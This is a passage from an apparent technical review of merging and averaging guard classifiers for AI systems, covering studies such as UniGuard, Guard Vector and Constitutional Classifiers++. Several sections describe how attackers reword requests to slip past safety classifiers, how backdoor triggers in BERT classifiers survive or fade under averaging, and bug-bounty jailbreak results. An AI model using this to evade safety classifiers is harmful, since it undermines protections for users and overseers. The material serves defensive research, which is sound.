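| Test and training data | TaskGuard | MultiTaskGuard | UniGuard | Gain from merging |
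|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, synthetic training data | 81.99 | 90.48 | 90.76 | 0.28 |
| Public datasets, real training data | 84.23 | 90.28 | 90.57 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa-large, synthetic training data | 57.89 | 67.97 | 68.85 | 0.88 |
| RoBERTa-large, real training data | 56.54 | 63.14 | 63.66 | 0.52 |
| DynaGuardrail | 86.16 | 88.54 | 89.52 | 0.98 |

(The paper prints 87.34 as TaskGuard's average on DynaGuardrail, but its four scores average 86.16.)

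Most of the improvement over TaskGuard comes before merging. In the first row, multi-task training adds 8.49 points and merging adds 0.28. Multi-task training here includes several changes, among them the million extra examples and two additional training objectives. MultiTaskGuard is close to the baseline of a single model trained on all the merged models' data, so the last column is the fairest estimate of what merging contributed.

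The individual scores behind these averages are mixed. On the public datasets with synthetic training data, more than half of the average gain comes from one toxicity dataset, SetFit, where F1 rose from 98.09 to 99.16. With real training data, merging lowered F1 on the same dataset from 98.91 to 98.31. Still, UniGuard scored higher than MultiTaskGuard in 26 of the 30 comparisons behind the table. This suggests the small gain is real, although the comparisons share models and test data, so they are not independent.

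O'Neill and colleagues report one score per model and no repeated runs in the main text or the appendix. LeanGuard's average F1 had a spread of 0.26 points across three seeds. If DynamoAI's classifiers vary by a similar amount, a gain of 0.28 could come from chance variation between training runs.

The public test requests were also probably not new to the models that were merged. The team trained the real-data versions on each benchmark's own training portion, or on data from the same domain if there was none. For the synthetic versions, they matched the policies to the benchmarks' harm categories and, where a benchmark had training data, gave the generator some of its unsafe prompts as examples. The most likely exception is OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is labelled as evaluation data. Merging added 0.01 points there with synthetic training data and 0.29 with real data.

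DynaGuardrail is a better test because the classifiers trained only on synthetic data, while a compliance officer and other annotators labelled the test sets by hand. Merging raised scores by 0.76 points on unsafe discussions, 0.68 on financial advice, 1.14 on tax advice and 1.32 on prompt injection. On prompt injection, MultiTaskGuard had scored a point below TaskGuard, and merging more than recovered the loss. However, training and testing used the same policies. The team also chose the mixtures by their validation scores, so if the validation data resembled the test sets, the search could have favoured mixtures that suited those test sets.

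### The average before the search

The paper also compares merging methods before and after the search on three of the public datasets. The scores from before the search show how an average performs with untuned weights. The table adds the MultiTaskGuard scores from the main results.

| Model | SafeGuard | ToxicChat | NVIDIA-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskGuard, synthetic data | 92.73 | 81.39 | 81.65 |
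| MultiTaskGuard, synthetic data | 96.50 | 97.24 | 86.46 |
| MultiTaskGuard, real data | 95.72 | 96.81 | 85.81 |
| Average, one step | 95.62 | 96.13 | 85.40 |
| Average, 50 steps | 96.48 | 96.82 | 85.94 |
| TIES, one step | 96.11 | 96.41 | 85.33 |
| TIES, 50 steps | 96.66 | 97.18 | 86.01 |

Across all three datasets, the one-step average scored 0.10 to 0.68 points below the version of MultiTaskGuard with real data and 0.88 to 1.11 points below the version with synthetic data.

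The rows may not be strictly comparable, because it is unclear which MultiTaskGuard was merged. The TaskGuard in the paper's comparison of merging methods is the one trained on synthetic data, but the scores for TIES after 50 steps are almost identical to those of the UniGuard trained on real data (96.72, 97.18 and 86.01). This uncertainty affects whether the search appears to have helped, because after 50 steps the average scored 0.01 to 0.76 points above the MultiTaskGuard trained on real data but 0.02 to 0.52 points below the one trained on synthetic data.

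The one-step average also weights each model in proportion to its F1 score, according to the appendix, so it is not quite a plain mean. Two models with F1 scores of 97 and 81 would still get nearly equal weights, about 0.54 and 0.46. A near-equal average of a strong model and a much weaker one might well score below the strong one, as the uniform averages of BERT and T5 did. The one-step result is therefore weak evidence about averaging eight classifiers of similar quality.

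### HM3: two tasks in one classifier

An operator who runs several guard models on every request could save time by merging them into one. Hackmann (2024), in *HM3*, tried this with small BERT encoders that other developers had published. One pair was a jailbreak classifier with two labels and a hate-speech classifier with three. Their output layers have different shapes, so Hackmann padded both with zeros to five outputs. In the table, each w stands for the row of weights that turns the encoder's final vector into one logit.

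| Output | Jailbreak classifier | Hate-speech classifier | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | w₁ | 0 | w₁/2 |
| Jailbreak | w₂ | 0 | w₂/2 |
| Hate speech | 0 | w₃ | w₃/2 |
| Normal | 0 | w₄ | w₄/2 |
| Offensive | 0 | w₅ | w₅/2 |

The merged model computes one set of probabilities from the first two outputs and another from the last three, so it can label a text both benign and offensive.

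The plain average halves every row, so it would also halve the logit margins if the encoder's vector stayed the same. This does not affect Hackmann's F1 scores, which depend only on the most probable label, but an operator with a fixed threshold would have to reset it. TIES avoids the halving because it averages only the non-zero entries of the task vectors. A zero-filled output layer in the base model makes each classifier's whole output layer part of its task vector.

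The second pair was a phishing detector and a classifier of positive and negative sentiment, both built on a larger BERT. The table gives the average F1 over each pair's two tasks.

| Model | Jailbreaks and hate speech | Phishing and sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.768 | 0.939 |
| Plain average | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| TIES | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| DARE with TIES, best of 500 | 0.829 | 0.925 |

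Plain averaging thus helped one pair by 3 points on a 100-point scale and hurt the other by almost 11.

The last row comes from a search with 500 trials. Each trial picks the share of task-vector entries that DARE keeps, usually a fairly low one, then merges the models and scores the result on 600 validation texts from each dataset. Whenever a merged model beats the previous best, Hackmann also scores it on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Because DARE drops entries at random, two trials with the same settings give different models, and the trials that kept few entries produced both the best and the worst ones. The method requires no gradient descent, but it uses labelled data to choose among the 500 random variants.

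A control experiment helps to explain the gain on the first pair. Hackmann merged each classifier with itself, so that the only effect was to reset random parts of its fine-tuning, and again kept the best of 500 results. F1 for hate speech rose from 0.619 to 0.729. It fell for the other three classifiers, for example from 0.924 to 0.844 for jailbreaks. Running the original jailbreak classifier beside the self-merged hate-speech classifier would therefore give an average F1 of

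(0.924 + 0.729) / 2 ≈ 0.827

which is almost the same as the 0.829 of the best merged model. Most of the gain may have come from undoing part of the hate-speech classifier's fine-tuning, which Hackmann suspects had overfitted. Combining it with another model may have added very little. The plain average also undoes some fine-tuning, since it keeps only half of each task vector.

The test data were mostly familiar to the models. To measure how much performance is lost in merging, Hackmann sampled phishing and sentiment texts from the same datasets that the original developers had used for fine-tuning. If some of these were training texts, the separate models could have memorised them, which would exaggerate the loss. The hate-speech tests also came from HateXplain, the dataset that the hate-speech classifier is named after. Many of the harmless examples were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark,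 which look very different from both jailbreaks and ordinary chat, so high scores on them could come from recognising the exam format rather than judging whether the text is harmful.

Some merges failed completely. When Hackmann merged three classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, the result labelled most texts in an emotion test as "anger". He saw this kind of failure several times and did not find the cause. Merging the jailbreak and hate-speech classifiers saved compute as expected, cutting total running time from 108 to 60 minutes. Much of this was loading time, and classification time fell by 37%.

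### Guard Vector: moving a guard to another language

Many guard models work best in English. At the Korean company KT, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, looked for a way to carry a guard's training over to other languages without new labels. They start with three models of the same architecture: a base language model, a guard fine-tuned from it, and a version of the base model with extra training in the target language. They then compute

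θ_new = θ_language + (θ_guard − θ_base)

The difference in brackets is the guard vector. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 as the base, Llama Guard 3 as the guard and a Korean version of Llama 3.1 as the language model. The Korean model's embeddings, output layer and normalisation layers do not change.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the guard and 0.47 in the Korean model. Adding the guard's change from the base to the Korean model's weight gives 0.47 + 0.06 = 0.53, which keeps both models' changes in full. A plain average of the guard and the Korean model would give 0.515, because averaging halves each change.

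A more important difference from averaging repeated fine-tunes is that only one of the models has learned to classify harm. Any quirk from Llama Guard 3's training run carries over in full to the new model, so guard vectors cannot reduce the variance between training runs.

The table compares F1 for the original guard with F1 after adding the guard vector, before any further training. The last two rows use ShieldGemma, a guard built on Google's Gemma 2, instead of Llama Guard 3.

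| Language | Test set | Original guard | With guard vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, main model | KT's own | 82.05 | 91.62 |
| Korean, main model | Kor Ethical QA | 83.29 | 94.80 |
| Korean, another model | Kor Ethical QA | 83.29 | 87.38 |
| Chinese | ChineseSafe | 43.52 | 48.14 |
| Japanese | LLM-jp Toxicity v2 | 73.40 | 80.66 |
| Korean, Gemma | KT's own | 63.79 | 74.39 |
| Korean, Gemma | Translated WildGuardMix | 35.07 | 45.36 |

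The gains are much larger than UniGuard's, and every test showed an improvement. But their size depends heavily on the language model. On Kor Ethical QA, one Korean model gained 11.5 points and another only 4.1. The Chinese score is still poor. Half of the ChineseSafe examples are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7.

The new model also misses fewer harmful responses but wrongly flags more harmless ones, a change that F1 alone doesn't show. On KT's own test set, recall rose from 69.6% to 84.9% and the false-positive rate from 0.08% to 0.41%. On Kor Ethical QA, recall rose from 71.4% to 90.4% and the false-positive rate from 0.03% to 0.37%. These are good trade-offs for most operators, but they don't show how much better the new model ranks responses. The original guard flagged Korean text very conservatively, so a lower threshold might have recovered some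 of the missing recall. Lee and colleagues also tested 108 harmless responses that contain alarming words. The original guard flagged one and the new model flagged five.

The main comparison also did not include the Korean model without the guard vector. That model can follow instructions, so it might have done fairly well if asked to classify the responses. Without this baseline, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the guard vector and how much from better Korean.

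Further training in Korean narrows the gap. The team fine-tuned both models on Korean responses cut off at various lengths, so that they could also judge answers still being written. On KT's test set, the original guard then reached 96.31 and the model with the guard vector 98.38, which reduced the difference from 9.6 points to 2.1. On Kor Ethical QA, the figures were 94.16 and 97.75. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 directly worked better than only adding the guard vector on KT's test set, but slightly worse on Kor Ethical QA. The method is therefore most useful when a developer has no labelled data in the new language.

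This experiment tests unfamiliar inputs more cleanly than the other two studies, because KT's test set and Kor Ethical QA were not used in training and the formula has no weights to tune. However, the classifiers judged model responses, not user requests, and one of the ingredient models had already been trained on large amounts of Korean. The experiment shows that merging can add missing knowledge of a language, but it does not test whether merging helps with requests that are unfamiliar to every ingredient model.

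### Shieldstral and the missing direct test

A more recent merge comes closer to averaging similar classifiers. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 3-billion-parameter guard that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. They trained one version on public safety datasets and the other on the same kind of data plus 4.4 million synthetic examples designed to teach fine distinctions between types of harm. They then merged both versions with a general instruction-following model, giving a weight of 0.6 to the version with synthetic data, 0.3 to the public-data version and 0.1 to the general model.

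The team merged the models with SLERP, which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

SLERP(v₀, v₁, t) = [sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω] v₀ + [sin(tω) / sin ω] v₁

Here ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t runs from 0 to 1. For models close to each other, the result is nearly a weighted average. If ω is 10° and t is 0.5, both coefficients are about 0.502 instead of 0.5.

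| Model | F1 on Aegis 2.0 validation data | F1 on fine-grained validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 88.5 | 61.1 |
| Public and synthetic data | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Merge of both with the instruction model | 88.0 | 88.7 |

The middle row is close to the demanding baseline of a single model trained on all the ingredients' data. The merged model's F1 was higher than this baseline's by 0.9 and 4.3 points on the two validation sets. This is the best available sign that merging guard models can do more than pool their training data.

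However, the 4.3-point gain came with a large drop in how often the model flags a text. On the fine-grained set, precision rose from 75.9% to 92.0% while recall fell from 95.0% to 85.7%. Together with the reported accuracies, these figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from roughly 53% to 13%. Calvi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. A higher threshold might have given the unmerged model a similar balance of precision and recall, so part of the gain could be a change in the score scale. Comparing the models' recall at the same false-positive rate would show whether it is.

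These validation sets did not come from new sources either, since the same language models generated the fine-grained validation data and the synthetic training data. The team also built a separate test set with different language models and a different list of harms, and the merged model had an F1 of 91.3 on it. But the ablation covers only the validation sets, so the test result doesn't show how much merging helped.

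A limited search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that averages the weights of repeated fine-tunes of one request classifier and tests the averaged model on entirely unseen sources, though one may exist. Some existing experiments have several of the necessary parts. For example, *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports results from 30 independent training runs to estimate a typical model's performance, and separately trains detectors without one type of jailbreak to test them on it.

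An average of those 30 models could not be fairly tested on the same data, because each run used a different random split, and a text in one model's test portion would almost certainly be in another's training portion. If each run trained on 80% of the texts, the chance that a given text was absent from all 30 training sets would be 0.2³⁰, or practically zero. Researchers could avoid this by leaving the same type of jailbreak out of training in every run, changing only the seed, and averaging the resulting models. This would show whether averaging helps on a new attack style, but ordinary requests from a new source would need a separate test.

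The table sets out how far each of the four merging studies bears on new requests.

| Study | Were the test data new to the ingredients? | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Mostly not on the public sets; partly on DynaGuardrail | A searched merge can slightly improve on a strong multi-policy classifier | Whether the gain survives new training runs or new policies |
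| Hackmann | Mostly not | Plain averaging of classifiers for different tasks can help or do serious harm | Whether averaging fine-tunes of one task helps on new requests |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes for the guard, but the language was familiar to the other model | Merging can carry safety training into another language | Whether averaging reduces errors that vary between training runs, or works on user requests |
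| Calvi and colleagues | No, in the comparison with the ingredients | A merge can have a higher F1 than one model trained on the pooled data | Whether the ranking improved, and whether the gain extends to new sources |

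## How averaged classifiers fare against adversarial inputs

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording a request until the classifier allows it. This differs from most distribution shifts because the new requests depend on the classifier's own mistakes. Weight averaging might still help if the models being averaged make different mistakes. Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested averaging against adversarial inputs, one on images and one on general text classification, but neither used requests to AI systems.

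### Known attacks, unseen families and adaptive testing

A fixed-set test runs a classifier on previously collected adversarial requests. A held-out-family test leaves one type of attack out of training, such as all attacks that alter spelling, and measures recall on that type. In adaptive testing, people attack the finished averaged classifier, see which requests it flags, and choose their next attempts accordingly.

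A good result on a fixed set of attacks does not show that a classifier will withstand adaptive testing, partly because of how such sets are built. Suppose classifiers A and B each miss 100 of the same 1,000 attacks, with 60 misses in common. If testers keep only the attacks that get past A, A catches none of the resulting set and B catches 40%, although the two are equally robust. An averaged classifier would have the same unearned advantage over one of its component models if that model's failures supplied the test set.

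Attackers can also try different inputs until one gets past the classifier. A classifier that misses one attempt in 1,000 would catch about 99.9% of a fixed set of attempts, but someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers who learn from their failures should need fewer attempts.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues screened prompts with a classifier that uses little compute and passed only the suspicious ones to a strong classifier. On a fixed test set, the pair sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since the first classifier removed many prompts that the strong one would have wrongly flagged. They warn that this gain may not make the system more robust, because an attacker may find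 it easier to get past the first classifier, and the strong one then never sees the prompt. Their test prompts included 2,500 from people who had been attacking other classifiers.

A fair adaptive test of weight averaging would give testers equal time with the averaged classifier and with a typical ingredient model, both set to the same false-positive rate. The testers need to attack the averaged classifier itself, since it can make mistakes that no ingredient makes. If the developer then trains on the testers' attacks, those attacks become another fixed set, and the retrained classifier needs a new round of testing.

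### Adapters Mixup

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, studied averaging on text that someone has altered to fool a classifier. They used adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the pretrained model stays fixed. One adapter learned from clean text and the other from adversarial text. If θ_0 is the pretrained model and Δ_clean and Δ_adv are the adapters, the mixed model is

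θ = θ_0 + β Δ_clean + (1 − β) Δ_adv

With β fixed at 0.5, this is a plain average of the two adapters. Adapters Mixup instead chooses β separately for each text. It runs the clean adapter on the text and computes the entropy of its predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when the adapter is unsure. It then compares H with the lowest and highest entropies on 100 clean training texts:

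α = (H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min)

If the clean texts had entropies from 0.05 to 0.65, a new text with an entropy of 0.50 would get α = 0.25, which suggests it is adversarial. The adversarial adapter gives a second estimate in a similar way, and β is the mean of the two estimates.

Nguyen and Le tested averaged classifiers on five two-class tasks: MRPC, RTE and SST-2 from the earlier BERT and T5 experiments, IMDB (a second set of film reviews), and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). The adversarial text came from six automated attacks, four that changed words and two that changed characters. The table gives RoBERTa-large's mean accuracy over the five tasks when training and testing used the same attack.

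| Model | Clean text | Changed words | Clean text | Changed characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training only | 91.7% | 49.7% | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| Adversarial training data only | 55.7% | 72.8% | 53.1% | 78.7% |
| One model trained on both | 89.8% | 65.6% | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| Plain average of whole models | 81.6% | 59.8% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| Plain average of adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
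| Adapters Mixup | 91.6% | 71.4% | 91.8% | 76.6% |

(The paper's main table prints 69.8 instead of 72.8 and 77.1 instead of 81.6, but its detailed scores average to the figures here.)

The plain average of adapters kept nearly all the accuracy on clean text and most of the gain on adversarial text. It also did about a point better than a single model trained on both kinds of text, a comparison that tests whether averaging helps beyond the extra data. With BERT, the gap on adversarial text was more than three points. Adapters could account for part of this difference, because the single model may have been fully fine-tuned.

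Averaging whole models worked much worse. Nguyen and Le suggest that independent training on such different data moved the models' weights in incompatible directions, whereas adapters change only a small part of the network. This agrees with earlier evidence that the weights of the averaged models need to stay close together.

On SST-2, one adversarial BERT adapter correctly classified 82.6% of the altered reviews but only 19.3% of the clean ones, far worse than guessing. It may have learned to give the opposite of the obvious answer, which works on training texts that fool ordinary classifiers. High accuracy on a fixed set of attacks can therefore come from a shortcut.

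Some of the benefit carried over to attack families absent from training. When the adversarial adapter had trained only on changed characters, the plain average of adapters scored 61.0% on changed words, compared with 49.7% for the clean model and 66.7% when the adapter had trained on the same attack. About two-thirds of the gain therefore survived. Only about one-third survived in the other direction, where an average trained on changed words scored 63.7% on changed characters, compared with 59.3% for the clean model and 72.9% with training on the same attack.

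Adding more specialised adapters made the plain average worse. The next table covers RoBERTa models trained on one, two or three word-changing attacks and tested on other attacks of that type. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, then on adversarial text.

| Attacks in training | Plain average of adapters | One model trained on all the data | Adapters Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6%, 64.7% | 89.9%, 60.4% | 91.6%, 65.7% |
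| 2 | 87.3%, 62.1% | 90.2%, 61.4% | 89.6%, 68.0% |
| 3 | 76.4%, 59.8% | 86.1%, 64.0% | 91.6%, 69.1% |

Performance on clean text probably drops because the clean adapter's share of an equal average falls from a half to a quarter. The drop on adversarial text suggests that the adversarial adapters also interfere with each other. With three attacks, a single model trained on all the data performed better than the plain average on both kinds of text.

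Adapters Mixup avoided this problem by changing the weights for each text, so it is no longer a single averaged classifier. It has to run the separate adapters before it can choose β, which removes much of its computational advantage over an output ensemble. Nguyen and Le suggest using the adversarial adapters only when β indicates an attack. In one test, this lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 85.6% and missed a quarter of the adversarial texts, but it required all the adapters at most about 30% of the time.

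Choosing β by entropy can also fail when a text makes the clean adapter confident but wrong. The adapter's entropy is then low, so the method gives it more weight. The experiments don't show how often attackers could exploit this. The adversarial texts appear to come from existing datasets, so the results cover known attacks and unseen families but not attacks adapted to the mixed model.

### Averages of robust image classifiers

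Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, attacked the averaged models directly. Their ingredients were image classifiers with adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst allowed change to each training image:

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ in Δ(x) of L( f(x + δ, θ), y ) ]

Here δ is a change to image x, and Δ(x) is the set of changes small enough to allow. The team measured size in three ways: the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), and the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ℓ2). A classifier that resists one kind of change often remains vulnerable to the others.

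The team trained a classifier to resist one kind of attack, fine-tuned copies of it to resist two others, and averaged the weights in various proportions. Changing the proportions smoothly shifted robustness from one kind of attack to another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best average correctly classified 42.0% of images under all three kinds of attack, compared with 47.2% for a single model trained on all three together. Averaging was less robust than joint training, but it let the developer change the balance without retraining.

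Some averages were more robust than the specialists they combined. On CIFAR-10, the model most resistant to ℓ2 changes was an average rather than the model fine-tuned for ℓ2. For ℓ∞, an average with 0.9 of the weight on the ℓ∞ specialist and 0.1 on its copy fine-tuned for ℓ2 was more robust than the specialist alone. This is the result most favourable to averaging, because the automated attacks targeted each model in turn. But the attacks all used one standard method, so people trying other approaches might have found more weaknesses.

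Croce and colleagues also tested averaged models on ordinary photographs and seven variants, including sketches, corrupted images and pictures with misleading textures. They compared 460 combinations of three robust models and one ordinary model, using up to about 1,300 labelled images from each dataset. The best single combination averaged 59.5% accuracy over all eight datasets, compared with 55.8% for ordinary training, 56.1% for adversarial training and 60.0% for an output ensemble of the same four models. Choosing a different combination for each dataset raised the mean to 64.2%. But the team chose the combinations using labels from the new datasets, so the results apply to adapting to a known shift. Those labels would not be available for a request classifier tested on a held-out source.

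### Whether some ingredients must already be robust

Both experiments included adversarially trained ingredients, which supports the argument that averaging can only preserve robustness that some ingredients already have. If every ingredient has learned only from plainly worded requests, they may all miss the same disguised ones, and their average will miss them too. The average could even miss more than a single ingredient would. In the earlier example with eight ingredients and a correlation of 0.2, if a harmful request's mean score is one standard deviation below the threshold, averaging lowers the chance of catching it from 15.9% to 3.4%.

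The starting model also matters. Croce and colleagues could turn a model robust to one kind of change into a model robust to another within a few epochs, but this did not work well when they started from an ordinary classifier. A developer who wants robust ingredients may therefore need to include adversarial examples in the shared training before making the copies. One robust ingredient is also not enough. In Nguyen and Le's tests, averaging whole models trained on clean text and on changed characters gave 47.4% accuracy on changed words, slightly less than the clean model's 49.7%.

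A reply is that ingredients also have accidental weaknesses, such as an odd reaction to one phrase that differs from run to run. Averaging could reduce these even without adversarial training. To see how much this might matter, suppose that an attacker tries many rewordings of one harmful request. Each ingredient's scores for these rewordings are normally distributed with a mean of 3 above the threshold and a variance of 1, and r is the correlation between two ingredients' scores. If the averaged classifier gives the mean score, the chance that at least one rewording gets through is:

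| Classifier | 1,000 rewordings | 1,000,000 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| One ingredient | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| Average of eight, r = 0.9 | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| Average of eight, r = 0.5 | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| Average of eight, r = 0.2 | 0.002% | 2% |

Averaging can make a blind search much harder when the ingredients have different weaknesses, but it barely helps when they share most of them. The small percentages are unreliable because they assume that scores are normally distributed far from the mean and that the attacker chooses rewordings at random. An attacker who learns which changes lower the score would concentrate on the weaknesses all the ingredients share. The reply is therefore plausible for careless or low-effort attacks but much less convincing for determined ones.

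### Tampered ingredients

A backdoor is an extreme case of a weakness in one of the averaged models, in which someone tampers with the model so that a hidden trigger in the input produces a label of their choice. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged the weights of six BERT classifiers, five of which had different backdoors. On film reviews, the triggers' mean success rate fell from 95.0% to 23.1%, close to the 18.4% error rate of an untampered model on the same triggered texts. On offensive-language detection, where the triggers made offensive text pass as harmless, it fell from 96.8% to 50.5%, against 42.4% for an untampered model. Smaller averages could fail badly. When Arora and colleagues combined a tampered film-review classifier with one clean model trained on a different set of reviews, one trigger still worked 99.5% of the time. In another test, the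 tampered model had trained for nine epochs and its clean partner for three, and the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time after averaging. The method also needs models trained for the same task. Developers should still check the source of every model, its training data and the pretrained model it was built from, because each backdoor in the main tests was in only one of the six models. A backdoor in the shared pretrained model or common training data could reach every model, leaving none without the backdoor to dilute its effect.

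### Constitutional Classifiers++

A developer can combine the scores of very different models instead of averaging similar ones. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic researchers described in January 2026, combines a linear probe on the protected model's activations with a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Both judge the protected model's response together with the request, whereas a request classifier judges only the request.

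The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final logit is

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2, so a strongly positive logit from the probe can outweigh a mildly negative one from the classifier.

A developer can't average the weights of the classifier and the probe, because most of the classifier's parameters have no counterpart in the probe. But both models' logits measure evidence of harm, and the developer can put them on a common scale.

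Cunningham and colleagues tested the combination on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every system set to flag 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chats. The probe and classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining two classifiers of different sizes gave only a modest gain. The probe probably helped more because its scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. A version that ran the classifier on only some exchanges was still more robust than the classifier alone, at about a hundredth of the compute. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which inflates the combinations' results, though equal weights were close to the best for the probe and classifier.

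They then paid people to attack complete systems, with rewards of up to $35,000. The attackers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attacker who got past the classifier could still fail, because some disguises also make the main model's answers worse. Two disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The team counted a vulnerability as high-risk when a single method produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

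| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and response | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

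The final system had a 73% lower rate of vulnerabilities than the oldest one and a 42% lower rate than the system with two separate classifiers. It clearly saved compute, using a small fraction as much, but the gain in robustness is uncertain because the vulnerability counts are so small. If the last two systems were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, the final one would have had at most one of their six combined vulnerabilities about half the time. The protected model, four of the eight questions and the rewards also changed between rounds, so the adaptive tests cannot isolate the benefit of combining scores. The fixed-set test does isolate that benefit, but it was not adaptive.

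Researchers at Anthropic have given different views of how well probes would withstand direct attack. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cautioned that probes might do relatively worse against such attacks, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is targeting. This matters because, by design, exchanges that the probe scores low never reach the separate classifier.

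No participant found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The same was true of the system with two separate classifiers during its bounty programme, but expert testers outside the programme later found such methods with substantial effort and automated tools. The results of adaptive testing therefore depend on who is testing and for how long.

A modest benefit from weight averaging would be hard to measure in a system this strong. If averaging halved the rate from 0.01 to 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4.5 million attempts on each system. A weaker classifier would fail more often, so the test would need far fewer attempts. A developer could also use both methods, by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes of the separate classifier and then combining the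 averaged classifier's score with the probe's. The probe might then catch some of the attacks that all the fine-tunes miss.

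## Changes in requests that averaging does not correct

Weight averaging usually preserves mistakes that all the ingredients share, and sometimes makes them more consistent. It can also fail when the ingredients are individually good classifiers but have learned the task in incompatible ways. These problems need different remedies, so a developer should find the cause before training more ingredients.

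### Errors on the wrong side of the threshold

Suppose a harmful request's mean score across ingredients is 0.5 below the threshold, with a variance of 1. A single ingredient misses it 69.1% of the time. By the earlier variance formula, averaging eight ingredients with a correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance to 0.3, and the averaged classifier misses the request 81.9% of the time. With unlimited ingredients, the figure would be 86.8%. The miss rate rises because averaging reduces the random variation that sometimes pushes a single ingredient's score above the threshold.

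Averaging can raise overall recall while lowering recall on a smaller group of harmful requests. Suppose 80% of harmful requests have a mean score 1 above the threshold and the other 20% have a mean score 0.5 below it. Averaging eight ingredients raises overall recall from 73.5% to 80.9%, but recall on the smaller group falls from 30.9% to 18.1%. If the two groups were about the same size, the gain in one would cancel out the loss in the other.

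Part of the loss comes from keeping the old threshold. As in the earlier example, averaging cuts the false-positive rate from 15.9% to 3.4% if harmless requests have a mean score 1 below the threshold. The developer can then lower the threshold until the rate returns to 15.9%. The table shows how often each classifier misses three kinds of harmful request.

| Mean score of the harmful request | One ingredient | Average, same threshold | Average, threshold reset |
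|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above the threshold | 15.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 below | 69.1% | 81.9% | 53.5% |
| 1.5 below | 93.3% | 99.7% | 97.2% |

After the reset, averaging helps with the second kind of request because these requests still have a higher mean score than harmless ones. The third kind has a lower mean score than harmless requests, so averaging makes the result worse at either threshold. A threshold low enough to catch half of the third kind would also flag 82% of harmless requests.

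A developer can recognise a shared error by running the ingredients separately on the harmful requests that the average misses. If nearly all the ingredients miss the same requests by similar margins, and resetting the threshold does not help, more training runs of the same kind are unlikely to help either. The developer then needs labelled examples of that kind of request, or a second model that makes different mistakes, such as a probe.

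### Shortcuts that every run learns

A shared error may come from a shortcut in the training data. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, recorded one as it developed while they fine-tuned detectors for prompt injections, including a type that stays dormant until the user does something ordinary, such as typing "thanks". They made each attack example by inserting a malicious instruction into the middle of a document. The harmless examples were unaltered documents from the same eight sources, which included Wikipedia, Enron emails and sets of chat instructions.

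One of the detectors was Meta's Prompt Guard 2, an encoder with 279 million parameters. The table shows its results on test documents after each pass through the training data.

| Epoch | F1, all sources | False-positive rate, all sources | False-positive rate, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4 | 0.05% | 0% |
| 2 | 93.8 | 2.63% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 94.1 | 4.68% | 47.2% |

A developer who selected checkpoints by F1 would pick the one from the third epoch, which flagged almost half of all harmless Wikipedia text. On every other source, the false-positive rate stayed at or below 3%. F1 rose because the third checkpoint caught about 213 more of the 4,004 attacks than the first, which outweighed about 185 extra false positives. Some of those extra catches probably came from the shortcut too, since a detector that flags more Wikipedia text also catches more of the attacks hidden in it.

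A second encoder, PIGuard, learned the same shortcut and flagged 39.2% of harmless Wikipedia text. This suggests the problem was not due to chance in a single run. But both encoders belong to the DeBERTa family, and only one fine-tuning run is reported for each.

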